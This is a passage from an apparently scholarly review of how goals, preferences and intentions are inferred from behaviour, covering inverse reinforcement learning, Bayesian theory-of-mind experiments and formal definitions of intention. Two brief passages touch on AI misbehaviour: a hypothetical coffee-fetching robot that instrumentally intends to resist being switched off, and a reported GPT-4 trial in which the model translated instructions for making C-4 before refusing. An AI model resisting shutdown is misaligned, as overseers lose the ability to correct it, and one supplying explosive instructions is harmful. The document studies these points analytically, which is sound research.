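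Armstrong is more hopeful. He describes the problem of learning what people value as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because we could extract the assumptions that people already use rather than having to discover the right ones from first principles.

That would be a good plan only if those assumptions are true. Observers' accuracy is better evidence of this than their agreement, because people can agree on something false, such as that a storm is angry. Observers in Berlin usually named the interaction that the experimenters had assigned, so their assumptions about the players were probably close to the truth.

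Even the record of the players' goals depends on the normative assumption that they were trying to do what the experimenters had told them to do. A player who wanted to disobey but always failed would have produced the same clips. This possibility is far-fetched, but the clips can't exclude it. The record for programmed agents depends less on interpretation, because an experimenter can read an agent's current state from the program. People's accuracy in judging goals can show that their assumptions work for one kind of agent, but not that they would work for a very different kind.

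Accuracy is harder to define for values. A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* worried that a system that copied people's assumptions would also copy their mistakes, and might act as if someone had values X when she actually had values Y. Armstrong asked what "actually" meant. The commenter suggested, as a rough definition, the values an observer would attribute to her after long reflection and with much more information. By this definition an observer can be wrong today, but the standard is still a human judgment, not an independent record like the one the Rutgers programs provided.

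### Whether preferences are facts

Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, denies that an agent's preferences are facts about the world. He was responding to a commenter, Veedrac, who accepted that simplicity cannot distinguish a planner and reward function from their mirror image. Veedrac thought it might still distinguish a physical person who competently pursues a good outcome from one who pursues a bad outcome so incompetently that the good one results.

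Armstrong answers that attributing preferences to someone is a stance, an interpretation that we adopt for a purpose. He compares it with Dennett's intentional stance, which we adopt to predict behaviour. We adopt the preference stance to find out what people want, so that we can help them get it. Predicting people's behaviour correctly is not enough to tell us how to help them, because an explanation and its mirror image make exactly the same predictions but recommend opposite ways of helping.

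In practice, we seem to predict people better by attributing plausible wants to them. Armstrong's explanation is that evolution has given us what he calls an empathy machine, a set of abilities for modelling others as human. Our goals and our expectations of one another evolved together, so we can easily use one to work out the other. An observer without this machinery would find our explanations complicated. "Thor is angry" is a much more complex explanation of lightning than electromagnetism, even though it seems simple to us.

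This explains well why the human interpretation feels natural, but it doesn't fully answer Veedrac. The degenerate explanations are short partly because they can reuse better ones. A program for the indifferent robot might compute what a robot that wanted to deliver the parcel would do, and then do it "without wanting to". If the robot really contains such a program, part of it ranks actions by their chance of delivering the parcel, and that is a fact about the robot whatever stance we take.

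We still need an assumption to infer what the robot wants from the ranking. An engineer could have written the same program by giving each action a score equal to the chance that delivery fails, then having the robot pick the action with the lowest score. We could describe that robot as wanting high scores and being very bad at getting them. We don't, because we assume that an agent wants whatever its choices tend to favour.

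### Looking inside the agent

Another objection to Armstrong's plan was that if we can't identify people's preferences from their behaviour, we can't identify their methods for inferring preferences that way either. In the comments on *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he agreed that extracting these methods is no easier, but denied that either task is hopeless. The theorem treats agents with the same policy as identical, but an observer who looks inside them may find that they work differently.

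For humans, Armstrong proposed looking for people's mental models of situations and the outcomes those models label as better or worse. We would then need the normative assumption that these labels correspond to what the person wants. The commenter pointed out that it isn't clear whose preferences each label describes. When Alice imagines what Bob wants, her brain presumably contains labels for his preferences, and we would have to avoid mistaking them for hers. Armstrong accepted that using neuroscience in this way was still mostly science fiction.

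A normative assumption can be simple, however, even if the goals we infer with it are complex. Suppose we can read an agent's code. One rule would be to look for a component that scores possible histories and another that uses the scores to choose actions. If we can verify that the agent always chooses its actions this way, we take the scores as its reward function. Otherwise, we conclude nothing. This short rule could recover a far longer reward function. It can't work for every program, because no general procedure can determine what arbitrary code does, and it wouldn't identify a reward function in a human brain. But a rule for humans could include assumptions that hold only for humans.

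This partly answers the worry about the third step. The rules that people use may be complicated because people are complicated. A much simpler rule might be enough for an agent built with an explicit goal. A trained language model is a harder case because it has no explicit goal.

### How wrong the assumptions can be

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer reward functions from behaviour. All its methods need a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how an agent's wants lead to its actions. No such model of people will ever be exactly right, so *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out which errors the standard models can tolerate.

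One standard model assumes that the agent always acts optimally. Another, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that it chooses better actions more often:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

Here β is a positive number. When it is large, the agent nearly always chooses the best action, and when it is close to 0, the agent chooses almost at random.

If we assume an agent follows the Boltzmann model and it doesn't, we can still learn which policies are best for it, as long as it sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. To rank all policies correctly, we can be wrong only about β. If we instead assume the agent is perfectly optimal, that assumption has to be exactly right.

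Skalse and Abate show that, under all the standard models, even a slight error about how the agent's actions affect its surroundings can lead to a very large error in the inferred rewards. The same is true of a slight error about the agent's discount factor, which measures how much less it values later rewards.

To see why, suppose that a woman values a reward next year at 0.9 of the same reward today, but an observer thinks the figure is 0.91. She accepts an offer that is worth 10 to her. One explanation that fits the observer's model is that she loses 90,990 now and gains 100,000 next year:

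−90,990 + (0.91 × 100,000) = 10

At her real discount factor, an offer with those rewards would be worth −990, and she would refuse it. The error is so large because two huge amounts almost cancel out. Excluding such extreme rewards would make an observer safer, but it requires a further assumption about what people want.

People may not have a fixed discount factor at all. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising costs 16 and the later benefit is worth 30, while going home is worth 0. Suppose that she discounts hyperbolically, as much research suggests people do, and divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, joining and then exercising is worth

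−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so she joins. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. An observer who assumed that she was perfectly rational and had a fixed discount factor would have to conclude that she doesn't mind paying for a membership she never uses. Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about the preferences of agents like her to identify the policy that would be best for them.

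### Assumptions that make goals identifiable

Economists face the same problem when they try to infer people's preferences from their choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the assumptions that solve it. Suppose our two-state robot now chooses with some randomness. Its policy consists of two numbers, the probability of taking the lift in each state, and these can't determine the four numbers in its reward function.

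An economist might therefore assume that the reward for one action in each state is known. That leaves two unknown rewards, which the robot's choices determine, provided we also know its discount factor, its beliefs and how random its choices are. Rawat and Rust warn that the assumption about the known rewards is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what would happen in new circumstances.

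They show that a perfect fit is easy to get with a trivial reward function, the logarithm of each action's probability. If the robot takes a working lift 90% of the time, the lift's reward is log 0.9, or about −0.11, and the ramp's is log 0.1, or about −2.30. Like the greedy explanation, this fits perfectly because we have written the behaviour into the rewards.

Another common assumption, rational expectations, is that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. This is false of the robot that wrongly thought the lift was out of order, and an economist who assumed it might conclude that the robot liked ramps. We can instead assume the goal and infer the beliefs. Researchers studying professional tennis players assumed that a server wants to win the game, and used the direction of the serves to infer how the server thought each direction affected the chance of winning.

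Observing an agent in different environments can also help. According to one result in the survey, an agent's behaviour in two environments that work differently enough determines its rewards up to a constant. This is consistent with Mindermann and Armstrong's claim that no number of environments is enough, because the result assumes that we know how the agent turns rewards into choices, while their theorem allows any planner.

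Behaviour is also harder to interpret when an agent is still learning, because its early choices may not reflect what it wants. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a film recommendation system whose user is still finding out which films she likes. If we assume only that she eventually does about as well as she could, we can learn her favourite kind of film but nothing more. A user who always watches thrillers may like only thrillers, or may like every kind of film equally.

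If she instead makes mistakes in the way the Boltzmann model describes, her choices reveal much more. Suppose β is 1 and she settles into watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%. Then thrillers are worth log 2 (about 0.69) more to her than comedies, and comedies are worth log 3 (about 1.10) more than westerns. A user who makes mistakes is therefore easier to understand than one who makes none, as long as we know what kind of mistakes she makes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit that the model is not a realistic account of human limitations, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know exactly how much every option was worth.

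The calculation also requires β to be positive. If β were −1, the same viewing habits would mean that she liked westerns best and thrillers least, and we could not tell from what she watched whether β was positive or negative. We can rule out a negative β by assuming that people tend to choose what they like. This assumption is probably true, but it is normative.

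## Simple models that reproduce human judgments

The third step of the argument from recognition is that something simpler can approximate how people discern agency. Researchers have tested this by building models from a few explicit assumptions and comparing the models' outputs with people's judgments.

### Inverse planning

Most of these models use inverse planning, which means inferring an agent's goals by asking which goals would make its actions a sensible plan. A planner works out how likely each action would be under each goal. Bayes' rule then reverses the inference:

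P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a woman leaves her office for either the café or the library, and we start by giving each a probability of 0.5. At the first corner she turns left. She would do this with probability 0.8 if she wanted the café and 0.3 if she wanted the library. The probability that she is going to the café is now

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.73

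A second left turn with the same probabilities raises the probability that she is going to the café to about 0.88. If she turns right at a third such corner, it falls to about 0.67, because the probability of a right turn is 0.2 if she is going to the café and 0.7 if she is going to the library.

The figures of 0.8 and 0.3 come from the planner. It usually calculates how much each turn is worth to her under each goal, then applies the Boltzmann model, so she normally takes the better turn but sometimes makes a mistake. If the model allowed no mistakes, one wrong turn would permanently rule out the café as her goal. This planner is a normative assumption of the kind Mindermann and Armstrong showed to be unavoidable.

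### Inferring beliefs as well as desires

Which way the woman turns also depends on what she believes. If she thinks the café is closed, walking past it is weak evidence about whether she likes coffee. Bayesian theory of mind extends inverse planning by inferring what an agent wants, believes and has seen together.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested such a model with animations of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) share two parking spots. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People judge that he likes Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he expected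 to find the Mexican truck, even though it never appears on the screen.

In the model, the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and plans a route to food he likes, with a small penalty for each step. The model starts with roughly equal probabilities for many combinations of beliefs and desires, then calculates which combinations make his route likely. The researchers fitted only β, which controls how often the student makes mistakes, to the participants' answers.

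They compared it with three simpler models. In "TrueBelief", the student always knows where the trucks are. In "NoCost", walking takes him no effort. "MotionHeuristic" predicts people's ratings directly from whether the student moves towards one truck or another, without representing a mind. It has ten weights, which were fitted to the ratings.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched the animations and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally thought was in the far spot. In the second, 176 people saw only his route and had to work out where three food carts were. They knew he preferred Afghani food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. In one case he looked at the north spot, went to the west one, then returned to the north and ate there. People concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the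 Afghani cart was in the west, but closed. If he had found the Colombian cart in the west, he would have gone on to look for the Afghani one in the east.

The table gives each model's correlation with people's average ratings, in scenarios that the researchers had held back when fitting the model:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
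| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Only the full model did well on all three. But MotionHeuristic matched it on beliefs, which casts some doubt on the view that people must be reasoning about minds. Baker and colleagues reply that MotionHeuristic's predictions mostly fell into two clusters and missed the variation within each. The heuristic also needed 48 newly fitted weights for the second experiment and still did much worse there.

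The correlation of 0.91 for desires mostly reflects differences between types of scenario. The scenarios fell into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Within a type, the model's predictions had almost no relation to people's ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07), partly because the ratings hardly varied. People's judgments about beliefs varied more within a type, and the model captured some of that variation.

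The researchers also left out five of their 78 scenarios because the student's behaviour did not fit the assumption that he was rational. These scenarios tested that assumption most directly. When a man walks past the lunch he wants for no apparent reason, people can usually suggest an explanation, perhaps that he is distracted, but this model can only treat his behaviour as a mistake.

### Detecting an intention

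These models assume the student wants something. Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka (2013), in *Towards Computational Models of Intention Detection and Intention Prediction*, modelled the earlier judgment of whether a series of movements has any intention behind it.

They began with an experiment that the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff published in 1995. An adult showed 18-month-old children a new toy, such as a dumbbell that comes apart. Some children saw the adult pull it apart, and others saw the adult try and fail three times. When they got the toy, the children who had seen only failed attempts pulled it apart about as often as the first group, although they had never seen anyone do it. Children who had only seen the adult handle the toy in other ways, or had seen no demonstration, showed no significant success.

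The model's rule is that an agent with a goal should keep getting further from where it started. A planning program finds the smallest number of actions needed to reach each state from the starting state, and the model calculates

score = steps that increase this distance / all steps

Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka recreated two of Meltzoff's toys, the dumbbell and a loop that fits over a prong, on an 8 × 8 grid. They wrote a sequence of hand movements for each kind of demonstration and added a random sequence.

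| Movement | Dumbbell | Loop and prong |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempt | 1 | 1 |
| Failed attempts | 0.83, 0.92 | 1, 1 |
| Other handling of the toy | 0.83 | 0.78, 0.78, 1 |
| Random movement | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| No movement | 0 | 0 |

Failed attempts scored much higher than random movement, but some of the other handling scored just as high. Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka explain that this handling had its own aim, and that the children in Meltzoff's study sometimes copied its result. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves the random sequences, which no child saw, as the only examples of aimless movement.

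The rule also has obvious exceptions. A rock rolling down a hill gets further from its starting point at every step, so it would score 1. The full model would exclude the rock by first checking whether an object can have intentions, but the paper describes that stage only in outline. A man who walks to a shop and straight home again would score 0.5, unless we treat the two journeys as separate goals, as the paper suggests.

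They then tried the score on surveillance videos of people in a lobby. In pilot tests, they asked viewers to rate how strongly each person intended something. Some viewers gave high ratings to a person who seemed to be wandering aimlessly, because he clearly intended to pass the time. So they instead asked 12 viewers to write down what each person intended. Across 11 clips, the answers varied less when the score was higher (a correlation of −0.69).

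Two clips account for nearly all of this result. Without the clips with the highest and lowest scores, the correlation among the other nine is about −0.08. Dropping the extremes weakens most correlations, but here it leaves almost none. The score seems to distinguish someone walking through the lobby from someone browsing while they wait, but there is little evidence that it can rank the cases in between.

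To guess which goal an agent has, Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka divide the length of the shortest route to each goal by the total distance the agent will have travelled if it now goes straight there. Suppose the café and the library are both 10 metres from the woman's office. She has walked 6 metres and is 4 metres from the café and 8 from the library. The café's ratio is 10/10, or 1, and the library's is 10/14, or about 0.71, so she is probably going to the café. In their experiments, this rule predicted the goal better than choosing either the nearest goal or the one that seemed most likely beforehand.

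### Agents and devices

Another way to detect agency is to ask whether a description in terms of goals predicts a system better than one that doesn't mention goals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's physical and intentional stances into two such descriptions. A device responds to its inputs according to a fixed rule, which may include some randomness. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. If we start by giving each description a probability of one half, then

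P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

One test used a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle was modelled either as a device that chooses each move based on its last move and whatever is in front of it, or as an agent that wants to reach one of the balloons.

The odds were more than 200 million to one that the triangle was a device when it moved in circles for 25 steps, and about 940 to one that it was an agent when it went straight to a balloon. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because simple reactions explained that route even less well than pursuing a goal did. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device.

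Orseau and colleagues discuss rocks and thermostats only informally. A falling stone follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. If we say that the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it takes that particular path, so it is better to treat it as a device. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. Part of the Go program AlphaGo turns board positions into moves, but describing how would take a huge list of numbers, so it is much simpler to say that it wants to win.

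The result depends on which kinds of agents and devices the model includes. In one test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. It counted as an agent if the model included agents that could change their goals; otherwise it counted as a device.

Allowing every possible device creates a different problem. Suppose a device can be any computer program, with shorter programs more probable. We can then redescribe any agent as a device whose program contains a planner and the agent's goal. The planner adds a fixed length to the program, so the odds in favour of agency have an upper limit, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, but they warn that everything might then look like an agent, since the time agents spend planning isn't penalised. To compensate, they propose making goals less probable too, for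 instance by counting the length of each goal's description twice. The size of the penalty we choose for goals affects which systems count as agents.

They did not compare their results with human judgments, though they thought doing so would be informative. Teo and Ong (2021), in *Learning from Agentic Actions*, made a related comparison. They showed 171 people a video in which a human, a robot vacuum cleaner or both pushed a blue box and then a pink one. Nine seconds later, a door opened. If someone pushed both boxes in order to open the door, both were probably needed, but if the pushes had no purpose, it is simpler to suppose that one box opened it.

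A model that assumed intention fitted people's judgments about the human very closely, but one that assumed no intention fitted their judgments about the vacuum cleaner poorly, apparently because people thought the vacuum cleaner had intentions too. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its intention to open the door at 5.66, compared with 6.38 for the human. Teo and Ong had decided in advance which model to use for each, so neither model explains how people decide whether something has intentions.

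### Goals that fit any system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask which beliefs and goals we could consistently attribute to a system if we knew how it would respond to every possible input. They describe a system by the surroundings it believes it is in and the event that would count as success. A description is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in those surroundings.

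Every system provably has at least one permissible description, though it may be trivial. Any system that behaves deterministically also has a description under which its behaviour is the only best one, because we can say it believes that doing anything else would leave it no chance of success.

We can also say that a rock, like Dennett's lectern, believes lying still is the only way to get what it wants. We can describe a thermostat as believing that any other pattern of switching would keep it from achieving its goals. McGregor and colleagues leave open whether thermostats are really agents, but they think a theory should explain in what sense a thermostat behaves like one, even if it lacks something that true agents have.

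McGregor and colleagues point out that their theorem challenges anyone who hopes to detect agents from behaviour, including Orseau and colleagues. Orseau and colleagues can reply that they asked only whether goals from a limited list predict the behaviour better than a device description does, not whether some goal fits it. In their grid, the list contained only balloons, so running in circles for its own sake could not count as the triangle's goal. This reply works only because someone left contrived goals off the list. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't yet show which descriptions are better than others. They suspect that the answer will involve limits on what a system can compute.

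They also show that the beliefs that fit a system's behaviour can differ from what its evidence supports. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once but can't tell whether its first action worked. There is a 0.9 chance that it did. The system should now choose action B, which would work if the first action failed, over action A, which would work only if the system had already succeeded. Someone who saw only that choice could reasonably say that the system believes it has failed, although success is nine times as likely as failure.

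### Who supplies the goals

Inverse planning has a similar weakness. According to *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), Bayesian methods typically consider only a finite list of goals or simple symbolic goals. One could object that whoever writes the list has already done the hard part for the model, since a person watching a stranger in the street has to think of the possible goals as well as choose between them.

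De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives an example in which background information is needed to choose between two explanations of the same action. Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. A Bayesian model can favour the second explanation if it already has the information that Ben hates anchovies, but his picking up the can doesn't provide that information.

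The food-truck experiments were fair in this respect, because the participants also knew which trucks there were. But neither the participants nor the model had to generate possible goals, so the results can't show that a simple model could do so.

Newer systems build more of the model automatically. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* replaces the list with open-ended computer programs that can represent subgoals, their order and physical constraints. *AutoToM* (2025) proposes a model of the agent's mind and adjusts it to each question. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model to estimate how likely each action is, given the agent's goal and beliefs.

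Such systems address the complaint that a researcher has to write everything by hand. But those that depend on a large language model are weaker evidence for the third step of the argument. The Bayesian part of such a system may still be short, but much of its information about people comes from a very large network trained on human writing. This suggests that recognising goals takes a simple method of reasoning and a great deal of knowledge, and only the method has so far been easy to write down.

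The assumption that agents are rational is easier to defend. In a model of observers, it is a hypothesis about what observers expect of agents, and experiments can test it whether or not agents really are rational. When Baker and colleagues removed the penalty for walking from the model, it predicted people's judgments much less well, which suggests that people do expect others to avoid needless effort.

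### Richer scenes

*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with scenes more realistic than a grid with three trucks. An agent built structures from blocks, and participants saw one of its actions and judged which of two structures it was trying to build. In other trials, they predicted an action. The paper's planning model, GenEA, correlated with people's judgments at 0.88, significantly better than simple heuristics or a standard method of robot planning. But the goal trials offered only two possible structures, so they too tested the choice between goals rather than the ability to think of them.

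*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) extends the method to pairs of people, whose relationship affects how socially difficult it is for them to do something together. The model that best fitted people's judgments combined this social difficulty with physical effort and the value of the goal. It could also infer the relationship from what the two people did. This is good evidence that inverse planning isn't limited to movement across a grid. But a language model supplied some of the details of each situation, so it isn't clear how much of the success is due to the simple part of the model.

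These successes also don't show that the models would work wherever people often fail to do what is best for them. Most of us would guess that the woman who joined a gym and never went had meant to exercise but couldn't bring herself to go. To reproduce that guess, a model would need to represent how people put things off more realistically than by assuming a rational planner with a fixed discount factor.

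### Matching people and being right

Nearly all the results above measure how closely a model matches human judgments, including mistaken ones, and most offer no independent record of the agent's aims. The hungry student, for example, was a triangle that the researchers moved along a chosen path, so there was no real desire for Mexican food to compare with people's judgments.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) instead scores models on whether they identify an agent's true destination. After seeing half of the route, a Bayesian model was right 34.8% of the time, and the best neural network reported for that stage 36.3%. After seeing 90% of the route, the Bayesian model was right 67.7% of the time, while the network reached only 55.6% even with the whole route. The comparison favours the Bayesian model, because the researchers gave it the agents' true movement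 rules, while the network had to learn from examples. So inverse planning can be accurate when its assumptions are true, but someone who applies it to an unfamiliar agent may not know whether they are.

Baker and colleagues think people's assumptions are probably close to the truth when someone is walking towards food, since humans have had a long time to become good at both doing this and watching others do it. In other situations, they suggest, we may expect people to be more rational than they are, which could explain why experiments on irrational choices are so surprising. A model built on the same expectation could then reproduce our judgments almost perfectly and still be wrong about what the person wanted.

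## Formal definitions of intention

Inverse planning can identify which goal on a list best explains an action, but an action has many effects, and we still need to know which of them the agent intended. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He seems to intend the payment but not the damage to the car. Most formal definitions give this result, but they require different information, and two of them don't distinguish the payment from the damage.

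Ward and colleagues give no figures, so suppose Bob values the payment at 100, the loss of his dilapidated garage at −15, and his regret about Alice's car at −5. He could instead burst a pipe and claim for flood damage. That would spare the car, but he would value the water damage to his garage and house at −40, and the insurer would pay such a claim only 30% of the time.

| Option | Chance of payment | Alice's car | Expected value to Bob |
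|---|---|---|---|
| Start a fire | 1 | Destroyed | 100 − 15 − 5 = 80 |
| Burst a pipe | 0.3 | Safe | 30 − 40 = −10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | Safe | 0 |

### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward and colleagues build up their definition in stages. In the first stage, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be at least as good for the agent as the one it chose, were that other action guaranteed to cause the outcome too. If Bob were sure to get the payment anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100 to him, more than the 80 from starting the fire, so he intends to get the payment. If Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would be worth −5 to him and he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

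Lawyers call this direct intent. The law also has a broader notion, indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain. Someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends to kill the people on board, and Bob likewise indirectly intends the loss of the car.

The test also applies to means. Suppose we add to the model that the fire destroys the garage and the insurer pays because the garage is gone. If lightning were certain to burn the garage down tonight, doing nothing would be worth 80, the same as starting the fire. Bob therefore intends to destroy his garage, although he would rather keep it. Ward and colleagues give a similar example of a robot that fetches coffee. It intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because each step is necessary for getting the coffee.

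The result for means depends on how finely the modeller chooses to divide up events, such as whether the car gets its own variable. If a single variable recorded whether the fire destroyed the garage and everything parked beside it, Bob would count as intending that whole outcome, including the destruction of the car.

The second version covers agents who have several reasons for acting. Suppose Bob hates Alice and would enjoy the loss of her car, which is worth 40 to him. The fire is now worth 125. Guaranteeing only the payment makes doing nothing worth 100, and guaranteeing only the loss of the car makes it worth 40. Neither is enough, so by the first version Bob intends neither, although these are his two reasons for starting the fire. The second version counts every outcome in a set as intended if guaranteeing the whole set would be enough and guaranteeing any smaller part of it would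 not. Guaranteeing both the payment and the loss of the car makes doing nothing worth 140, so Bob intends both.

The proviso about smaller sets excludes irrelevant effects, but also some that the agent welcomes. If the loss of the car were worth only +10 to Bob, the fire would be worth 95, and guaranteeing the payment would be enough by itself. He would then not intend to destroy the car, even if he looked forward to it. He intends to destroy it only when its loss is worth more to him than the garage, so that he would burn the garage down just to destroy the car. This threshold is reasonable, though anyone who thinks a little spite is enough for intention would set it lower.

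The third stage allows for chance. Suppose that on one night in ten, faulty wiring would burn the garage down whatever Bob did. On those nights his match makes no difference to the payment, so he should not count as intentionally causing it. Ward and colleagues therefore guarantee the outcome in only some of the ways chance could turn out, and again require that no smaller set of these would be enough.

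This requirement can give the wrong result. Suppose that it rains on nine nights in ten and that the weather affects nothing Bob cares about. If the payment were guaranteed only on rainy nights, doing nothing would be worth 90, which already beats the fire, so guaranteeing it on dry nights too is unnecessary. In a model whose only outcomes are the payment and the car, the definition therefore implies that Bob intentionally causes the payment when it rains but not when it is dry. No one would describe Bob this way, and the flaw seems to be in the exact definition rather than in the idea behind it.

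The probabilities and values are all the agent's own. Ward and colleagues give an example from the philosophical literature in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Nervous, he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis does not intend this death, because in his model the pedestrian and the uncle are two people. Likewise, if Bob's policy had lapsed without his knowledge, he would still have started the fire to get the payment. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, in the agent's own model, its decision is a cause of that outcome.

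The definition also assumes that the agent does what it judges best. Suppose the garage is worth 120 to Bob, so that the fire is worth −25. He knows this, but he can't resist the thought of the money and starts the fire anyway. Doing nothing is already better without guaranteeing any outcomes, so by the second and third versions Bob intends nothing. Most of us would say that he did it for the insurance. The definition of intention therefore contains the normative assumption that Mindermann and Armstrong showed to be unavoidable.

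### Testing for intention from outside

To apply this definition, an observer needs Bob's causal model, his utility function (how much each outcome is worth to him) and the other actions he could have taken. An observer can't learn these just by watching the garage burn. With only the arrows of the model, an observer can rule out some intentions, because an intended outcome must lie on a path from the decision to something the agent values. If Bob did not care about Alice's car, no arrow would lead from the car to his utility, and he could not intend its destruction. Since he slightly regrets destroying it, there is an arrow, and the observer needs the utility values to determine whether he intended it.

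Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version that doesn't use the utility function. The observer fixes the outcome in the real world and sees whether the agent changes its policy. If we paid Bob's claim in advance and he put the matches away, he had intended the payment. If we sent Alice's car to the scrapyard and he started the fire anyway, he had not intended to destroy it. The two versions provably agree if the agent chooses a best policy whatever we fix, and chooses its original policy over an alternative only when the original is strictly better. But the observer has to intervene before the agent acts or be able to rerun the situation, which is easier with software than with people.

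They apply this version to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In the standard game the coin is always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on the standard game, the agent ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of it, so this agent had intended to get the coin.

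Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that its first reply was intended to get him medical help. They have to assume that a reply with a different meaning amounts to a change of policy, and they admit that it is unclear how well such terms fit language models.

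Another trial gave a less convincing result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have revealed to the model what the instructions were for, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling a model that an outcome is fixed also gives it other information, just as telling a robot that the lift will fail could lead it to suspect a power cut.

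### Blocking the outcome instead

In the Intentional Agency Experiment, the experimenter tells the agent that its chosen action would fail to produce the outcome, then checks whether the agent turns to the next most likely way of producing it. Suppose the outcome being tested is the insurance payment. Bob passes the first round because the fire is the surest way to get the payment. He then learns that the insurer would not pay for a fire. The best remaining way to get the payment is to burst a pipe, but that would lose him money on average, so he does nothing. He therefore fails the second round and scores one.

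The fire is also the option most likely to destroy Alice's car, but he would start it even if he learned that the car would survive. Like Anscombe's indifferent workman, he gets a score of one for a side effect. The experiment therefore gives the payment and the car's destruction the same score, while Ward and colleagues' definition counts only the payment as intended.

Blocking an outcome and asking only whether Bob would still start the fire is enough to separate his aim from the side effect. He would not start it if he learned that there would be no payment, but he would if he learned that the car would survive. The experiment goes wrong because it also requires him to pursue the payment by the next best means, no matter what that takes. It therefore measures how far an agent would go for an outcome, and an agent may intend an outcome without being willing to go far for it.

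Even the simpler question needs the refinement that handles agents who act for several reasons. The Bob who hates Alice would still start the fire if we blocked only the payment (the fire would still be worth 25 to him) or only the damage to the car (85). He would not start it if we blocked both.

In a laboratory, a tester can block outcomes for a robot without knowing its utility function, but the robot has to believe what the tester tells it.

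### Comparing an action with its alternatives

Ward and colleagues developed their definition from one in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). The earlier definition has three parts. Under the first, which covers actions, an agent intends an action if it had at least one alternative and expected the action to be at least as good as any other. Bob intends to start the fire. A person with epilepsy does not intend a seizure, because they had no alternative. If someone acts with a gun to his head, whether he intends the action depends on whether we count refusing, and dying, as one of his options.

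Under the second part, an agent intends to affect a variable, such as whether the insurer pays, if some alternative action would be at least as good once the variable is fixed at the value it would have had after the agent's action. Several variables may have to be fixed together, in which case no smaller set can be enough. Ward and colleagues' second stage takes this test from here. By this test, Bob intends to affect whether he is paid but not what happens to Alice's car.

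An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up with. Suppose a doctor removes part of a patient's lung as the only hope of curing a cancer, and the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that the doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived but did not intend the death. Under the third part of the definition, as Ward and colleagues restate it, an agent intends to bring about a particular value if it intends to affect the variable, the value is possible given its action, and no other possible value would be better for the agent.

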